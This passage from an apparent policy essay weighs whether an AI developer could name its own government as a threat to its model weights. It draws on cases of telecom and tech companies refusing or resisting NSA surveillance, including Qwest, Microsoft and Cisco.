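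That is hard to guarantee in a cleared company. Government warnings about foreign threats would describe what Chinese or Russian hackers do, but they are unlikely to describe the NSA's own methods. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which like the NSA is part of the Pentagon, vets the facility security officer and the head of the insider-threat program, and neither can keep the job without a clearance. A security officer who suspected the NSA would have to weigh the risk to her career before investigating it. No public case shows officials using clearances to stop such an investigation, but a company can't rule it out.

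A company can reduce the problem by dividing the work between cleared staff, who handle classified warnings and deal with the government, and uncleared staff, who approve access to the weights and read the logs. It can also buy threat reports from private firms and send a copy of its logs to an outside auditor. These measures cost money and slow people down, and some would keep the staff with the best intelligence about attackers from seeing part of the evidence.

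### A private threat model

A threat model is a company's account of who might attack it and how. A private threat model can list the home state even if the published framework doesn't. Listing it matters because, as the case of the engineer shows, planning for "any top-tier state" would miss some of what a domestic agency can do. An ordinary plan for foreign spies wouldn't include uncleared approvers, a second source of threat reports, or instructions for an employee whose own government has approached her.

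The instructions can't stay entirely private, since employees have to know them, but they don't have to single out the United States. A rule could require staff to report any government official from any country, including one from the NSA, who asks for weights without going through the legal department. A defense customer would have trouble objecting to that rule, although the nondisclosure problem would remain if the request itself were classified.

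The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the plan. A company could drop its own government from its list of security threats when it won a contract, and nobody outside would know.

The plan might also leak. Amodei's internal memo of February 27 was in the press by March 4, and by March 17 a Pentagon official was citing it in a court declaration. Judge Lin noted that the officials who designated Anthropic couldn't have relied on a memo that hadn't yet leaked, so it didn't help the government there. A threat model that named the NSA could do more damage, because it would support the government's claim that the company was hostile. The company could also have to hand over the document in a lawsuit, since opponents in civil cases can usually demand relevant records. The document might be protected if lawyers wrote it to give legal advice, but then the company would have trouble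 using it as an everyday security plan.

It is less clear whether cleared staff would have to report the plan. The rules require reports about spying, about employees who may be unreliable and about changes that might affect the company's eligibility for a clearance. A list of possible attackers doesn't obviously fall under any of these, and companies must not make reports based on rumor or innuendo. Still, the duty to report "adverse information" is broad, and a cautious security officer might think that a colleague who wanted defenses against US intelligence had become a risk. Inspectors could also find the document if the company kept it at a cleared site. Storing it elsewhere and leaving it out of the classified program's paperwork would lower both risks without hiding anything the rules require the company to report.

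A company worried only about retaliation is usually still better off keeping its plan private. If the plan had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, and officials reacted twice as badly to a leak as to a published sentence, the expected harm from keeping it private would be two-fifths of the harm from publishing. The two would be equal only if a leak were five times as damaging as publishing. These numbers are guesses, but the risk of a leak alone seems a weak reason to name a government publicly.

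### Redacted reports and outside reviewers

An outside reviewer who reads the private plan could make up for some of the secrecy. Anthropic's policy provides for reviewers who receive nearly complete versions of its risk reports and publish comments on them, ideally within 30 days. They judge whether the reasoning is sound and whether the company had good grounds for its redactions in the public version. Anthropic must also disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly.

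A reviewer could therefore tell the public that a passage about possible attackers was missing, that the company's reasons for removing it were fair and that the plan was adequate. Readers would know that somebody without a stake in the company had read the passage, but not which governments it covered, because reviewers must keep confidential information secret, including matters of national security.

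The arrangement has gaps that matter especially when the threat is the company's own government. Anthropic requires a full review only when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times. In any review, Anthropic may withhold whatever the law forbids it to share, which would include any classified warnings behind the plan. The policy bars reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic but sets no similar rule about ties to the government. A reviewer hoping for Pentagon work might be as reluctant as the company to discuss the NSA.

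A reviewer could help most by answering the narrower question of whether the company's plan leaves out any state because of its nationality. If the reviewer publicly answered no, employees and foreign customers would learn that the plan included the home state, without the company naming it in a framework. Officials could draw the same conclusion, but they would have less to quote, and the statement would apply equally to every government that might want the weights.

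## Telecom companies that refused or went along

The second part of the reply is that companies with security clearances resist government overreach and still sell to the government. Telephone companies are the usual example, especially Qwest, a Denver company that refused a request from the National Security Agency in 2001. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the agency withheld contracts in retaliation. If he was right, the case shows that a supplier can refuse the government but lose contracts as a result.

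### The meeting at Fort Meade

Qwest was already close to the intelligence agencies. *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration* (Gilmore, 2007) reposts a Denver Post article describing Nacchio's court filings. According to those filings, one secret agency had concluded that only Qwest could meet a contract's requirements. The agency phoned Qwest whenever its share price swung, and worried that Germany's Deutsche Telekom might buy the company.

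On February 27, 2001, Nacchio and James Payne, who ran Qwest's government division, visited the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Nacchio said they went to discuss Groundbreaker, a plan to hand the agency's ordinary telephone and computer systems to private contractors. The NSA also made another request, which is blacked out in the public versions of the court papers. Payne later said Qwest had told the agency it couldn't do something that Qwest's general counsel had ruled out, and that Nacchio might have agreed if someone had found a legal way to do it.

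Nobody outside the case knows exactly what the request was. Sources quoted in 5280's *Oral Argument Today in Joseph Nacchio Appeal* said the NSA wanted to put monitoring equipment on the switches that carry local calls. An unnamed official told the New York Times that the agency was interested only in foreigners on Qwest's network and that Nacchio had misunderstood. The surveillance blog emptywheel pointed out in *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007) that the official's statement comes close to admitting that the NSA did ask for something.

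On July 31, 2001, the NSA awarded the Groundbreaker contract to a team led by Computer Sciences Corporation that included Verizon, according to an agency press release reprinted by Daily Kos (2007). Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, said the agency did this in retaliation.

### The government's version

Prosecutors answered that Qwest had received some of the work. They filed a document listing the company among more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the winning team, according to emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007). They also pointed out that Payne had described the February meeting as a "howdy call" rather than a discussion of Groundbreaker. The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie".

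The dates also weaken the claim. The NSA announced the Groundbreaker competition in March 2001, after the meeting, so it had no Groundbreaker contract with Qwest to cancel. At worst, it steered a later award to another company. The prosecutors' document doesn't rule that out, because a place on a vendor list can be worth very little.

Nacchio had an obvious motive to claim retaliation. In April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading for selling Qwest shares in the spring of 2001 while he knew the company might miss its revenue targets. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to forfeit $52 million. His defense was that he had expected secret contracts to make up the shortfall, and retaliation would explain why they never arrived.

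Judge Edward Nottingham let Nacchio tell jurors that he had left Fort Meade optimistic about NSA revenue, but not what else had happened there, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007). Nottingham thought the alleged retaliation was irrelevant to the charges. An appeals panel agreed that he could exclude the classified evidence. In *United States v. Nacchio* (2008), Judge McConnell reasoned that an executive who knows both good and bad secrets about his company must either disclose them or not trade, so the evidence couldn't clear Nacchio even if it proved everything he said. The panel ordered a new trial because of a separate error over an expert witness, but the full court then upheld the conviction.

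No court therefore decided whether the NSA had retaliated. Payne, who was not on trial, supports Nacchio on one point, that the agency asked for something Qwest's lawyers had ruled out. Emptywheel noted that the government's filing did not dispute this. The main evidence that Qwest lost the work because it refused is Nacchio's own account.

### How much Qwest might have lost

News reports give very different figures for the lost business, partly because they count different things. CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* mentioned a $100 million project, while Nakashima and Eggen's *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* reported the alleged withdrawal of a $200 million contract. The ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says* put the loss at hundreds of millions. Washington Merry-Go-Round (2013) and a Rocky Mountain News article reposted in Forno's *Documents* (2007)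 both gave a figure of $2 billion, but for different projects.

| Reported sum | What it referred to | Why it is a poor measure of Qwest's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A project for discussion at Fort Meade | Qwest had not won it |
| $200 million | An NSA contract allegedly withdrawn | The claim comes from Nacchio's filings |
| Hundreds of millions | Secret government work in general | Nacchio expected it but had not secured it |
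| $2 billion | All of Groundbreaker | Many contractors shared it |
| $2 billion | GovNet, a proposed private network for the government | The plan never produced a contract |

Qwest had forecast revenue of $21.3 billion to $21.7 billion for 2001, so a $200 million contract would have been about 0.9 percent of that year's sales. Nacchio cut the forecast by $1 billion that September, and the contract would have made up a fifth of the cut. Losing it would have hurt Qwest but would not have decided the company's future.

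Qwest seems to have kept its place in the federal market. A reader commenting on emptywheel quoted a biography from Payne's next employer, Bechtel, that credited him with running a $400 million division at Qwest and raising its revenue by 300 percent in three years. The biography gives no dates, so some of that growth may have come before Qwest's refusal.

### The phone records and the Olympics

In the fall of 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the government asked Qwest for its customers' phone records. Nacchio's lawyer, Herbert Stern, said that Nacchio asked whether officials had a warrant, learned that they had none and didn't want to seek one, and decided that the request broke telecommunications privacy law. JURIST's *Qwest cites privacy law basis for refusing NSA access to phone data* (2006) reported this explanation in May 2006, after USA Today had revealed the program.

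USA Today also reported that the NSA warned Qwest that refusing could jeopardize its government contracts, according to *Was Qwest's Nacchio punished for rebuffing Bush demands?*, a post on Steve Benen's blog. If the report is right, the warning is better evidence for premise 3, on the government's will to retaliate, than the Groundbreaker award is, because we don't have to guess why Qwest lost a competition. But the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and a warning doesn't show that the government actually retaliated.

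Qwest may also have cooperated at times. The *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 draft by the agency's inspector general that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, identifies companies only by letter. It says that in early 2002 the NSA asked "Company E", possibly Qwest, for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The company's chief executive agreed on February 11, and eight days later the company sent a written proposal for copying the records. Talks continued into 2003, but the company's general counsel decided against helping.

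Company E was probably Qwest, as emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA* presumes. The Wall Street Journal reported that Qwest had worked with the FBI and the NSA to collect text messages and email around Salt Lake City for six months, according to KSL's *NSA was spying on Salt Lake City during Olympics*. PressFrom's *Former NSA executive* (2019) reported that Nacchio said he knew of no such cooperation, but that officials could have gone to other executives without telling him.

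### The companies that cooperated

Other carriers were quicker to help. On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect certain communications and phone records without warrants. According to the inspector general, two companies had already contacted the agency to ask what they could do. That month, NSA staff met officials with security clearances at Companies A, B and C, and all three companies agreed to take part. Together they gave the NSA access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States.

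The clearances helped the government get phone records. Cleared staff at Companies A and B assembled the records and sent them to the NSA over classified circuits, some of them every hour. Compartmentalization helped the companies cooperate without most of their employees knowing, though an AI company might use it to keep its government at a distance.

USA Today named AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth as the companies that had handed over records, though it later said it could not establish that Verizon or BellSouth had a contract with the NSA to do so. The documents are clearer about the later period, when the collection ran under court orders. A government filing and a court order cited in EFF's *Request for Judicial Notice* (2015) show that the NSA collected phone records in bulk from AT&T, Verizon, Verizon Wireless and Sprint. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a civil-liberties group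 that sued over the surveillance.)

Some cooperating companies had doubts. In June 2003 Company C asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and an order to comply, and it got both in August. After the New York Times exposed the warrantless program in December 2005, another provider said it would rather hand over phone records under a court order, and the NSA obtained one in May 2006. Company F, an internet provider, did not take part because it feared lawsuits. The NSA had told companies that taking part was voluntary. The NSA's inspector general described these talks without mentioning any penalty for Company F, but the agency was reviewing itself and may not have looked for one.

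### Payments and immunity

The government paid for some of this help. In 2013 the Washington Post reported from a leaked budget that the NSA had set aside $278 million that year to pay American companies for access to their networks. Even if AT&T and Verizon had received all of that money, it would have equaled about 0.1 percent of their combined revenue. The New York Times reported that the CIA was separately paying AT&T more than $10 million a year for call data.

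Under contracts from 2003 and 2004, three phone companies placed employees in FBI offices with access to their own companies' databases, so that they could answer requests at once, according to a Justice Department report quoted by emptywheel. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010) found that the bureau then obtained records through emergency letters and other informal requests that broke legal requirements. An FBI manager had relied on an assurance from one carrier's analyst that lawyers had approved the letters. OpenAI's plan to put engineers inside the military carries a similar risk, because employees who work beside a customer every day may stop checking its requests.

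Legal risk seems to have worried the companies more than money did. Customers had filed dozens of lawsuits over the surveillance, and Congress ended most of them with the FISA Amendments Act, signed on July 10, 2008. Under the act, a court had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the program was lawful and authorized by the president. The NSA had sent 147 request letters between 2001 and 2006. A federal appeals court upheld this immunity in 2011.

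Nacchio's allegations came up while Congress was debating immunity. Kevin Bankston, an EFF lawyer, argued that a request made before September 11 undercut the companies' claim to have acted in good faith to help fight terrorism. Congress granted immunity anyway, so a company that had helped the government avoided much of the legal cost, while one that had refused got no reward. Suppliers that expect the same treatment have less reason to refuse.

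### Sprint and Verizon

Two carriers questioned the phone-record orders after the program had moved under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on such orders in secret. Sprint received an order for all its customers' call records in early 2009, and its executives met Justice Department officials several times to ask how the law could justify it. The answers did not satisfy Sprint, and its lawyer Michael Sussmann wrote a petition to challenge the order. Before Sprint filed it, officials agreed to show the company several secret rulings explaining the legal reasoning. Sprint then dropped the challenge and kept supplying records, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. revealed secret legal basis for NSA program to Sprint, documents show* (2014).

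Sprint got an explanation by threatening to sue. No other carrier is known to have demanded one before the Snowden leaks. No report mentions a penalty for Sprint. The public learned of the episode in May 2014, and even then the government blacked out Sprint's name, though an official confirmed it to the Post. The program was by then public and unpopular, and Sprint had begun looking for a way to correct the impression that no phone company had questioned it.

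Verizon did file a petition on January 22, 2014, after the program had become public. Federal judge Richard Leon had ruled in December that the collection was probably unconstitutional, and Verizon asked the surveillance court to "vacate, modify, or reaffirm" its order in light of that ruling. It promised to keep complying in the meantime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2014), which omits the company's name, upheld the order in March. Judge Rosemary Collyer relied on a 1979 Supreme Court decision that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial.

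emptywheel's *The Verizon Publicity Stunt, Mosaic Theory, and Collective Fourth Amendment Rights* (2014) considered the petition more an inquiry than a challenge, since Verizon mainly asked whether the court had considered Leon's opinion. The word "stunt" seems unfair, because the law required the company to file under seal. Collyer allowed the papers to be unsealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

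### Refusing without naming

| Company | What it objected to | What it did | Time until the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest | An undisclosed NSA request, February 2001 | Refused | Over six years |
| Qwest | Handing over phone records, fall 2001 | Refused | Over four years |
| Company F | Helping to collect email, 2002 | Stayed out | Over ten years |
| Company C | Continuing without a written legal opinion, 2003 | Continued after the attorney general's order | Ten years |
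| Sprint | An order for all call records, 2009 | Prepared a challenge, then dropped it | Over four years |
| Verizon | An order for call records, January 2014 | Petitioned and lost | Three months |

Each company objected privately to a particular demand, which supports the claim that a supplier can refuse a government demand. Qwest may have suffered for refusing, but there is no sign that Company F or Sprint did. These cases are much weaker evidence of what would happen to a supplier that publicly named its government as a threat, because none of the companies is known to have put the US government on a published list of attackers.

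The carriers' silence is also weak evidence that they were afraid to name the government as a threat. The surveillance programs were classified, and the later court orders barred companies from disclosing them, so a carrier could not have published the facts that would justify naming the NSA. Carriers also had no equivalent of an AI developer's security framework, where a list of attackers would naturally go. Some companies may have refused without the public knowing. In 2014 an internet company challenged demands made under a different surveillance law, and its name is withheld in the version of the ruling described in the ACLU's *This Secret Court Opinion Reveals Mystery Tech Firm Challenged NSA Surveillance Order*.

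Two phone companies come closer to being counterexamples. Credo Mobile, a small American company that resells mobile service, campaigned openly against NSA surveillance, but it had no known defense business to lose. Vodafone, a British multinational, disclosed in 2014 that some governments had direct access to its networks. It declined to name them, partly because they might retaliate against its local staff. Vodafone's caution fits premise 2, that a government would take naming as hostility, but the company was worried about arrests rather than lost contracts.

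### How phone companies differ from AI developers

Phone companies need the government's permission to operate. The Federal Communications Commission licenses the airwaves that mobile carriers use and authorizes international service, and state commissions oversee local carriers. A carrier that called the government an attacker would be accusing its own licensor. AI developers in the United States need no comparable license, though the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic shows that the government has other ways to stop a product. Regulators can also punish a carrier for cooperating with the government. After the phone-record reports, the ACLU of Oregon filed a complaint against Verizon and Qwest with the state's utility commission.

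The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 also requires phone companies to design their networks so that officials with legal authority can intercept calls. A carrier therefore can't promise to keep its own government out. It could still promise to stop covert access, but it would have to explain why one agency may use the wiretap system while another counts as an intruder. No such law requires AI developers to give officials access to their weights, so they can more easily treat any unauthorized government access as theft.

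A supplier's bargaining power also depends on how easily the government can replace it. The NSA needed the few companies whose switches carried most international calls, and no newcomer could quickly replace them. Those companies used their strong position mainly to ask for legal cover. Qwest was outside that group, so the NSA could more easily do without it. An AI developer is more like Qwest, as the Pentagon showed when it quickly replaced Anthropic.

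An AI developer asked to hand over its weights would also have a stronger commercial reason to refuse than AT&T or Verizon had, because the weights are its most valuable property. The phone companies handed over records about their customers, who bore most of the harm and mostly didn't know about it.

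## Cloud and software companies that called government spying a threat

The phone companies kept their objections private, partly because the law required it. After the Snowden leaks began in June 2013, several software and equipment companies complained publicly about their own government. Two of the most outspoken, Microsoft and Cisco, were large Pentagon suppliers. Their experience is the best evidence that a defense supplier can publicly name its own government as a threat.

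### What Microsoft wrote in December 2013

Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, gave the company's response to the leaks in *Protecting customer data from government snooping*. He wrote that such snooping "potentially now constitutes an 'advanced persistent threat'", alongside sophisticated malware. The security firm Mandiant had made that term famous ten months earlier in a report on hackers from the Chinese army.

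Smith was more careful in the rest of the post. He attributed the spying to "some governments" and the evidence to press stories, began his sentence about the harm with "If true", and added that Microsoft had no direct evidence of anyone breaching customer data. He never mentioned the NSA or called the United States an attacker. He came closest in his last paragraph, where he wrote of wanting to live in a country that the Constitution protects.

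Trade reporters named the government for him, under headlines such as Silicon UK's *Microsoft Tags US Government As A ‘Persistent Threat’*. An official who saw only the headline would have thought that one of the Pentagon's main software suppliers had accused Washington of hacking. The hedges let Microsoft deny having said so, but they didn't stop people from reading the post that way. What happened to Microsoft afterwards is therefore a partial test of what happens when a supplier names its own government, even though Microsoft only hinted.

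Smith also limited his condemnation to covert access. He accepted legal compulsion, which Microsoft could contest in court, and wanted governments to use "legal process rather than technological brute force". He announced three sets of measures.

First, Microsoft would encrypt customers' content by default on its way to and from the company, between its data centers and in storage, all by the end of 2014. It also adopted perfect forward secrecy, which uses a fresh key for each session so that a stolen key doesn't unlock old traffic. These steps work against any eavesdropper, including one tapping a private cable.

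The second was a legal promise to tell business and government customers when Microsoft received an order for their data, to fight any gag order that forbade this, and to object when a government demanded content stored in another country. The third was a network of "transparency centers" in Europe, the Americas and Asia, where government customers could inspect Microsoft's source code for back doors. Smith was offering these largely to foreign governments that might otherwise buy from someone else.

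### What Microsoft sold to the Pentagon before and after

In December 2012 the Defense Department had signed a three-year, $617 million license deal for Microsoft products (Lyle, 2012, *DOD Awards First Joint Licensing Agreement*). The Navy had signed another worth $700 million some months earlier. GovConWire (2013) relayed a report that the department was Microsoft's largest customer, but the $617 million deal came to about $206 million a year, or 0.3 percent of Microsoft's $78 billion revenue in its 2013 financial year. Like Anthropic in 2025, Microsoft didn't depend on direct defense sales to survive.

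The Pentagon kept buying from Microsoft. In February 2016 it told its branches to move about four million devices to Windows 10. In October 2019 it gave Microsoft a ten-year cloud contract, known as JEDI, worth up to $10 billion (Harney, 2019, *Microsoft Wins $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract, Beating Amazon*). Amazon went to court, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021 and started again. Microsoft shares the resulting contract, worth up to $9 billion, with three other companies (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). It covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). In 2026 the Pentagon announced a $9.7 billion contract with Dell for Microsoft services, which it described as a consolidation of existing budgets.

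These awards rule out a lasting blacklist, but Microsoft might have won more contracts without the 2013 post, especially for classified work. The most prominent award came six years later, under a different administration. MIT Technology Review noted President Trump's public hostility to Amazon, Microsoft's main rival, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos. Amazon was the favorite, with higher security clearances and about 48 percent of the cloud market to Microsoft's 17 percent, so officials who still resented Microsoft could easily have justified choosing Amazon. Their choice of Microsoft is some evidence that the post did no lasting harm, but Trump's hostility to Bezos may explain it just as well.

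The Pentagon also had few alternatives. Before the 2022 award, the government had indicated that only Amazon and Microsoft could meet its cloud requirements, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon awards $9bn cloud contract to Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft* (2022). Microsoft was even harder to avoid on the desktop, since the 2012 deal alone covered nearly three-quarters of the department's personnel. A customer with so few alternatives may renew its license even when it is angry with the supplier.

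Microsoft and Google signed an open letter against government surveillance in December 2013, while Amazon and Oracle did not. All four won a share of the work in 2022, which is modest evidence that officials didn't choose suppliers by their politics.

### Yahoo, Google and the court cases

Yahoo had fought the government in secret years before Snowden. In 2007 it refused to obey directives that required it to help collect the communications of people believed to be abroad. According to ODNI (2014), an official summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court upheld the directives on April 25, 2008. Two weeks later the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt. The court refused to suspend its order, and within days Yahoo was reporting on its compliance. It lost its appeal that August.

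The Intercept (2014) reported that the government had threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day, and cited a Washington Post report that officials used the ruling to press other companies into complying. Yahoo was not an important defense supplier, so officials had no contracts to take away, but they could pressure it without them. Yahoo could not describe the fight until September 2014, when the government released about 1,500 pages of documents. According to Feeney (2014), its general counsel then wrote that Yahoo had refused "unconstitutional and overbroad surveillance".

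Google put most of its effort into engineering. In 2012 it approved a plan to encrypt traffic between its data centers, and in June 2013 it sped the plan up, according to *Google tries to thwart Internet spying*, a Washington Post article reprinted by HeraldNet. Company officials told the reporter that they wanted to thwart both the NSA and foreign agencies. Eric Grosse, who ran Google's security engineering, called government agencies "among the most skilled players in this game". These statements come close to a public threat model that lists the US government alongside China and Russia.

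News broke in October that the NSA had tapped those links. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said he was "outraged", according to Business Insider's *Google's Chief Legal Officer Is 'Outraged' At NSA Snooping On Google's Networks*. Google's product announcement five months later, *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability*, was much milder. It said the company had made internal encryption a priority after "last summer's revelations", but not whose conduct they had revealed. Google had little defense business in 2013 and won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract nine years later, so its bluntness is weaker evidence about military suppliers than Microsoft's caution.

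Microsoft meanwhile took the government to court repeatedly. In the same month as Smith's post, federal agents got a warrant for the emails of a suspected drug trafficker. Microsoft found that the emails were stored in Dublin and refused to hand them over. It agreed to a contempt finding, which allowed it to appeal, and won in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. Agents obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2018), which recounts this history.

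Microsoft did better against secrecy orders. In April 2016 it sued over the gag orders that kept it from telling customers about demands for their data. It had received 2,576 such orders in 18 months, and 68 percent had no end date, according to Microsoft's *Keeping secrecy the exception, not the rule* (2016). The suit was Microsoft's fourth public case against the US government over customers' privacy. One earlier case ended in a settlement that let Microsoft publish the number of requests it received, and in another the government withdrew a national security letter (a demand for records that doesn't need a judge's approval). Microsoft dropped the 2016 suit after the Justice Department issued stricter guidelines, according to JURIST's *Microsoft drops suit against US Department of Justice* (2017).

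Microsoft was still complaining publicly about secrecy orders in September 2019, in *Ensuring secrecy orders are the exception not the rule* (2019), a month before it won JEDI. This is better evidence than its 2013 post, which came six years before the award. But a company that sues over gag orders is accusing officials of stretching a statute, not of breaking into its systems.

### Cisco and the intercepted routers

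Among defense suppliers, Cisco, which makes much of the equipment that carries internet traffic, named its own government most clearly. In May 2014 the press published photographs that appeared to show staff of the National Security Agency (NSA) opening Cisco shipments on their way to customers and altering the contents. Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, responded in a post on behalf of the whole leadership team. He wrote that actions by the US government had "overreached" and identified the NSA as the agency accused of compromising Cisco's products. He added that Cisco would react the same way to anything that harmed a customer's security, "regardless of what country or form of government" was responsible.

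Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama in writing. *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014) quotes him as writing, "We simply cannot operate this way." Like Smith, he hedged with the words "If these allegations are true", according to Silicon UK's *Cisco’s Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying*.

In September 2014, four months after the protest, the Pentagon signed a support agreement with Cisco that could run until June 2019. Cisco's *About the DOD JELA* describes it as open to every part of the Defense Department and covering classified network services. The Pentagon followed it with a deal worth up to $724 million (GovConWire, 2019), and later with a three-year contract with a ceiling of $1.18 billion (AFCEA, *DISA Selects Cisco for Software Support in $1.18 Billion Effort*).

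This case fits the question best. With its chief executive's backing, a large supplier named an intelligence agency, and by the fall it was signing a Pentagon-wide contract. If officials took offense, it didn't prevent that contract.

The Cisco case is a limited guide for AI developers. The Pentagon was buying support for Cisco equipment it already owned, and replacing thousands of routers would have cost it far more than a support contract. The $1.18 billion contract specified Cisco's own branded service. Officials had probably begun planning the 2014 agreement before the protest. Cisco was also answering a specific published allegation, whereas an AI developer that named the NSA in a security framework would be listing it among the attackers it expected in future.

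Some customers weren't impressed, either. Many of the dozens of replies beneath Chandler's post called it damage control. One reader, who said he ran a large technology budget, wrote that the post was useless without tools to check whether anyone had tampered with his equipment. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that naming the agency helped Cisco little by itself. Microsoft, by contrast, offered encryption along with its complaint.

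### Tor and Meta

Neither the Tor Project nor Meta fits the commercial argument's assumption that companies keep quiet because they depend on the government's money, so both are useful examples.

The Tor Project is a small American nonprofit that maintains software for using the internet anonymously. The software relays each user's traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, so no single relay can identify both the user and the site she is visiting. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory began the work, and the government went on paying for it. In 2013 the project received about $1.8 million from the US government, more than half of its income, according to The Guardian. Part of that came from the Pentagon through a research institute.

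Tor's developers nevertheless planned publicly for surveillance by the government that funded them. Their 2004 design paper, which a Navy researcher co-wrote, says that Tor can't protect users from someone able to watch the whole network at once. The paper defines this attacker by capability, and the NSA was the agency most likely to have that capability. When The Guardian published NSA slides in October 2013 about the agency's efforts to unmask Tor users, the project's leaders discussed the agency by name and explained which of its methods seemed to work.

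Tor's funders benefited from this openness. The State Department wanted dissidents abroad to be able to get around censors, and few dissidents would trust a tool that its makers had left open to American spies. No government customer benefits in quite that way from an AI developer's openness. Tor's government money also came as grants and research contracts, mostly from agencies other than the one doing the spying. Still, Tor depended on the government for a far larger share of its income than Anthropic did, and it spoke out anyway. That dependence also carried a risk. In March 2025 the administration tried to cut off the Open Technology Fund, a government-financed body that supports Tor, though as part of wider budget cuts and not over anything Tor had published.

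Meta, by contrast, had little defense revenue to protect. In November 2022 it reported that it had removed a network of fake Facebook and Instagram accounts aimed at Afghanistan, Iran, Russia, Central Asia and elsewhere. Meta said the people behind the network had tried to hide their identities, but its investigation found links to "individuals associated with the US military". Two months earlier, The Washington Post had reported that the Pentagon was reviewing its secret online influence work after Facebook and Twitter took down suspicious accounts. No report describes any punishment of Meta. Two years after its disclosure, Meta opened its Llama models to defense contractors.

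Meta didn't identify any attackers in its 2025 framework for AI, probably because the framework is a different kind of document from its threat reports. Those reports describe operations that Meta's investigators have caught, so leaving out the American one would have looked like a cover-up. The framework is about thefts that haven't happened, and a company can name its own government much more easily when it has evidence.

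| Company and date | Significant defense supplier then? | What it did | Named, hinted or only resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | No | Fought secret directives in court | Only resisted |
| Google, 2013–2014 | No, minor sales | Encrypted links between data centers | Named the NSA to reporters, hinted in its own post |
| Microsoft, December 2013 | Yes | Announced encryption, legal challenges and code reviews | Hinted |
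| Microsoft, 2013–2019 | Yes | Went to court over gag orders and data in Ireland | Only resisted |
| Cisco, May 2014 | Yes | Protested over intercepted equipment | Named the NSA |
| Tor Project, 2013 | No, but mostly government-funded | Designed against surveillance by any state | Named the NSA |
| Meta, November 2022 | No | Exposed a covert influence campaign | Named people linked to the US military |

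Of the two biggest defense suppliers in the table, Microsoft hinted while Cisco named the agency, and both kept winning Pentagon contracts. The sample is too small to conclude that suppliers are generally quieter than other companies.

### Why foreign customers reward it

Cisco and Microsoft were writing for buyers abroad at least as much as for Washington. Cisco told investors in May 2014 that customers in some developing economies had put off purchases because of the NSA scandal. Microsoft earned nearly half its revenue outside the United States, so losing 1 percent of those sales would have cost it about $365 million a year, more than the $206 million a year that the Pentagon's 2012 license deal was worth. By that comparison, the 2013 post was a sensible commercial decision even if it risked annoying the Pentagon.

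Smith was open about the commercial motive. "People won't use technology they don't trust," he said in Microsoft's *Tech Company Coalition Supports Global Surveillance Principles* (2013). When the company sued over gag orders in 2016, a legal expert quoted in CIO Australia's *Business imperatives drove Microsoft to sue US government* (2016) attributed the decision largely to business concerns. This motive makes the resistance more credible in one way, since a company that profits from resisting will probably keep doing it. But the resistance may weaken if foreign customers stop caring about government spying.

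In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press later reported that the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email, though Microsoft said it had never cut off its services to the court. The episode turned European officials' abstract worry about American law into a practical fear that Washington might switch off the software their offices used.

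Microsoft responded with a set of European commitments on April 30, 2025. Smith, by then its president, promised to go to court if "any government anywhere in the world" ordered the company to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this promise into contracts with European governments. He cited the company's past lawsuits against the US government as a reason for customers to believe him. Once again, he didn't name the United States as the possible source of such an order, though no other government was at all likely to give one.

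Cloud companies then began selling protection as a product. In June 2025 Microsoft offered European customers a "sovereign" cloud, in which staff living in Europe control remote access to the systems and customers can hold their own encryption keys. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own local management and a planned investment of €7.8 billion. Google sells versions that a European partner operates and versions that run without an internet connection. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for cloud services worth up to €180 million and included bidders' exposure to foreign law among its criteria.

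These offers may provide only limited protection from the US government. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, who ran legal affairs for Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but added that this had never happened. Storing data in Germany doesn't exempt it from the CLOUD Act, because the same company still controls it. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds is a stronger defense, because Microsoft can't hand over the data in readable form.

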